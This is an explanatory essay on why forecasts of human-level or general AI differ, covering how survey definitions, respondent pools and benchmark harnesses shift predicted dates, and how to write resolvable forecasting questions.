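In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups about a looser kind of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a machine that could carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports the answers of 170 people. Their median dates for such a machine were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%.

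Grace and colleagues used a stricter definition than Müller and Bostrom and expected looser definitions to produce earlier dates. Respondents to their 2016 survey gave a 50% chance of meeting the definition by 2061, 21 years later than the 2040 date in Müller and Bostrom's older survey, which is consistent with that expectation. But the surveys also differed in who responded, so the definition may not explain the whole gap. In the older survey, 72 of the 170 responses came from people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their median was 2040, while the medians of the other three groups were between 2048 and 2050.

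The method of averaging matters even more. Müller and Bostrom's mean date for a 50% chance was 2081, because people could choose any year up to 5000 and a few chose very distant ones. When the mean is used, the looser definition has the later date.

Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have explained what they meant by "most". It could refer to most professions on a list or to the professions that employ most people. A machine that could replace drivers, shop assistants and office clerks would cover a large share of workers but only a few job titles. One expert also objected that it was impossible to say what a "typical human" was, though Müller and Bostrom persuaded that person to answer anyway.

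The same respondents forecast how long it would take to get from HLMI to machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within 30 years. Changing the reference group from a typical human to every human, and requiring a large margin, therefore added years or decades.

*Forecasting Transformative AI* reports a 2018 survey that isolates the effect of breadth better, because it asked the same people about several thresholds. The median respondent thought that AI could already do 21.5% of the tasks people are paid to do, and that this would rise to 40% in five years and 60% in ten. The median forecasts gave AI a 50% chance of reaching 90% of tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50. On these forecasts, going from 90% to 99% would take as long as going from 21.5% to 90%. Two people could therefore agree about the future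 of AI and still give dates 25 years apart, if one is predicting when machines will surpass people "at most tasks" and the other "at practically all tasks".

### Current forecasts and what they forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round from April and May 2026 and sets several conditions for AGI. The system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labor. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The standard is how well professionals performed in 2025, so it does not rise as people get better tools.

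Panelists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it did happen, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters also gave it an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

If there is an 80% chance that AGI happens at all, and a 50% chance that it then happens by 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, not 50%. The experts' 75% date is 2065, so the overall chance by then is 60%. The even-chance date is therefore about 2057, which is approximate because it combines medians from two questions.

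A footnote to the same article describes AGI differently, as a system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, so a machine could outperform 90% of professionals and still not qualify.

A 2025 survey by AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) much earlier, at 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. But HLMI here means AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. This definition excludes physical work and sets no condition on cost.

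| Forecast | What has to happen | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, 2025 survey | AI beats humans at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| Grace and colleagues, HLMI | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| LEAP superforecasters | The panel agrees that AI outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 |
| LEAP experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
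| Grace and colleagues, FAOL | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |

The definitions explain only part of these differences. AI that beat skilled professionals at every cognitive task would meet most of LEAP's definition, which requires only 90% of the tasks in each occupation. Yet the AI Futures date is 20 years earlier than the experts' date. Cost and commercial availability could explain a few years of the gap, and "humans" might mean ordinary people instead of strong professionals. The rest probably comes from who answered. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* says that the survey helps track a worldview in which automated AI research causes a surge in AI abilities, and people who take that idea seriously may have been more likely to take part. Sarma and colleagues similarly find that people with the same training, employer and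 data often disagree even when they use the same definition.

The AI Futures Project reports that the 2025 forecasts were about right on benchmarks. But people who expected HLMI after 2030 did about as well as people who expected it sooner, so the forecasters' record does not show whether HLMI is on track for 2030 or will arrive later.

LEAP's forecasts about benchmarks have been too cautious. Its median expert expected the best model to score 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one quarter's problems soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. In the 2026 round, the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of the year. METR measured one of 3 hours and 6 minutes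 before the survey closed.

The forecasting site Metaculus defines AGI with specific tests. Its question on "weakly general" AI requires one system that can pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize, score 90% on a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, and explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* with less than 100 hours of play. Its stricter question requires a two-hour Turing test with images and audio, high scores on knowledge and programming tests, and a robot that can assemble a complicated model car. Sarma and colleagues report that by 2025 forecasts for such questions had fallen from about 50 years away to about five, even for criteria that include robotics.

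These questions combine several views of what it means to surpass humans. The 100-hour limit concerns learning, and the requirement for one system concerns breadth. The forecast date depends on whichever condition will be met last, so a forecast for the stricter question may mostly be a forecast about robots.

Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that François Chollet also brought his date for AGI forward after the ARC-AGI-3 result of GPT-6 Astra, which launched in September 2026, saying that progress was twice as fast as he had expected. This is consistent with ARC Prize's refusal to call Astra AGI, because a result can fall short of a criterion and still be evidence that the criterion will soon be met.

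Other people had less reason to change their forecasts. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the result impressive but expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. Success in small games with fixed rules is weaker evidence for someone whose criterion is dependable performance at open-ended real-world tasks. The choice of benchmark also matters. Pixel Magazine notes that Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 but scored no higher on the Artificial Analysis index.

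### When a stricter threshold costs only months

If an ability grows at a steady exponential rate, one can calculate how long a stricter threshold delays the date. For a threshold *k* times as high, and an ability that doubles every *d* months,

delay = *d* × log₂(*k*).

Suppose one person thinks AI will surpass programmers when its time horizon reaches one working day, and another thinks the horizon must reach ten. To get from one threshold to the other, the horizon has to double about 3.32 times. This takes about 12 months at METR's latest rate of 3.6 months per doubling, and about 23 months at the older rate of seven.

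The table applies the formula to METR's latest rate and to estimated rates for earlier periods from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025).

| Period | Doubling time | Delay if tasks must be 10 times as long | Delay if tasks must be 100 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 23 months | 46 months |
| 2024 | 185 days | 20 months | 40 months |
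| 2025, to August | 135 days | 15 months | 29 months |
| METR's report of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 12 months | 24 months |

The same formula can estimate how much longer it would take to reach dependable work. If GPT-5's success curve held at 99% reliability, its 50% horizon would be about 300 times as long as its 99% horizon. Moving from 50% to 99% reliability at the same task length would take very roughly 30 months at the current rate and nearly five years at the older one.

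Disputes over thresholds matter less when progress is fast. On the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, the best score rose from 7.8% in July 2026 to 62.7% at the start of September. Setting the threshold for success at 60% instead of 20% would have changed the date it was reached by only a few weeks.

The formula cannot be applied when a criterion does not correspond to any point on the trend. The AI Futures Project forecasts when there will be an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it is unclear what time horizon this requires, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. This leaves no value of *k* to put into the formula, and a faster trend does not settle the disagreement. They also report that people strongly disagree about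 whether the trend will speed up as models improve, so *d* is uncertain too.

They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. They subtract one from the speed-up, so a programmer who works 1.5 times as fast counts as 0.5, and estimate how often that number doubles. This measure is closer to what an automated coder would do for a company, but it still requires a guess about how large a speed-up would make the human programmers dispensable.

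Under most criteria, METR's time horizon cannot fully settle when machines will surpass humans, because it has little bearing on how a machine learns or how many occupations it could take over. Two people who disagree about those things may accept every point on METR's chart and still give dates decades apart.

### Writing a question that people can resolve

A forecast question has to specify everything that a claim of superiority does, plus a deadline and a way to decide the answer. AI Impacts gives two examples of what can go wrong. If machines replace every hairdresser because the machines are cheaper, but their haircuts are slightly worse, a question about "human-level" hairdressing has no clear answer. If a few customers will always prefer human waiters, a question that requires machines to replace every waiter may never resolve, even after nearly all waiters have lost their jobs.

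The test setup can decide how a forecasting question resolves. Suppose a question had asked whether any model would score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026. Astra passed that mark with OpenAI's adapter but not with ARC Prize's standard harness, so both sides could have claimed to be right. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch. A question should therefore specify the harness, the version of the scoring rules, and whether later corrections count. If the benchmark changes over time, as LiveCodeBench Pro does, the question should also specify the set of problems.

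Grace and colleagues call a task feasible when one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. This definition suits a survey because it covers tasks that laboratories may have no interest in, such as folding laundry. But if no laboratory tries, nobody can check the forecast, so questions about feasibility are especially hard to resolve. A question that has to be resolved should ask whether someone has publicly demonstrated the ability.

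LEAP lets a majority of its panel decide instead of using a test. This method nearly always gives an answer and can use evidence nobody foresaw. However, forecasters must then predict what the panelists will believe, and the panelists may read the definition differently. Metaculus's specific tests leave less to judgment but can become obsolete. For example, the Loebner Prize is no longer held. Whoever decides should also have nothing to gain from the decision. For that reason, Eli Lifland, who decided how the 2025 AI Futures questions resolved, agreed to stay anonymous on the leaderboard.

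The survey item on Go could become a resolvable question like this:

> By December 31, 2033, will a Go program have won at least 60 games in a published 100-game match against players ranked in the world's top ten? Before the match, the program must have learned from no more than 50,000 games, including human games, games against itself and games it only simulated. It may read anything written about Go, but every game record it reads counts toward the limit. Each side has two hours per game. The developers must let an independent auditor inspect the training records. If no such match has taken place by the deadline, the answer is no.

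Sixty wins are just enough for the approximate 95% interval to exclude an even match. The limit on simulated games closes the loophole in the original wording, and the rule on reading lets the program use books, as human players do. The last sentence ensures that the question resolves, but a "no" might mean only that nobody held the match. Forecasters who expect that should give "yes" a lower probability than they would give to the program having the ability.
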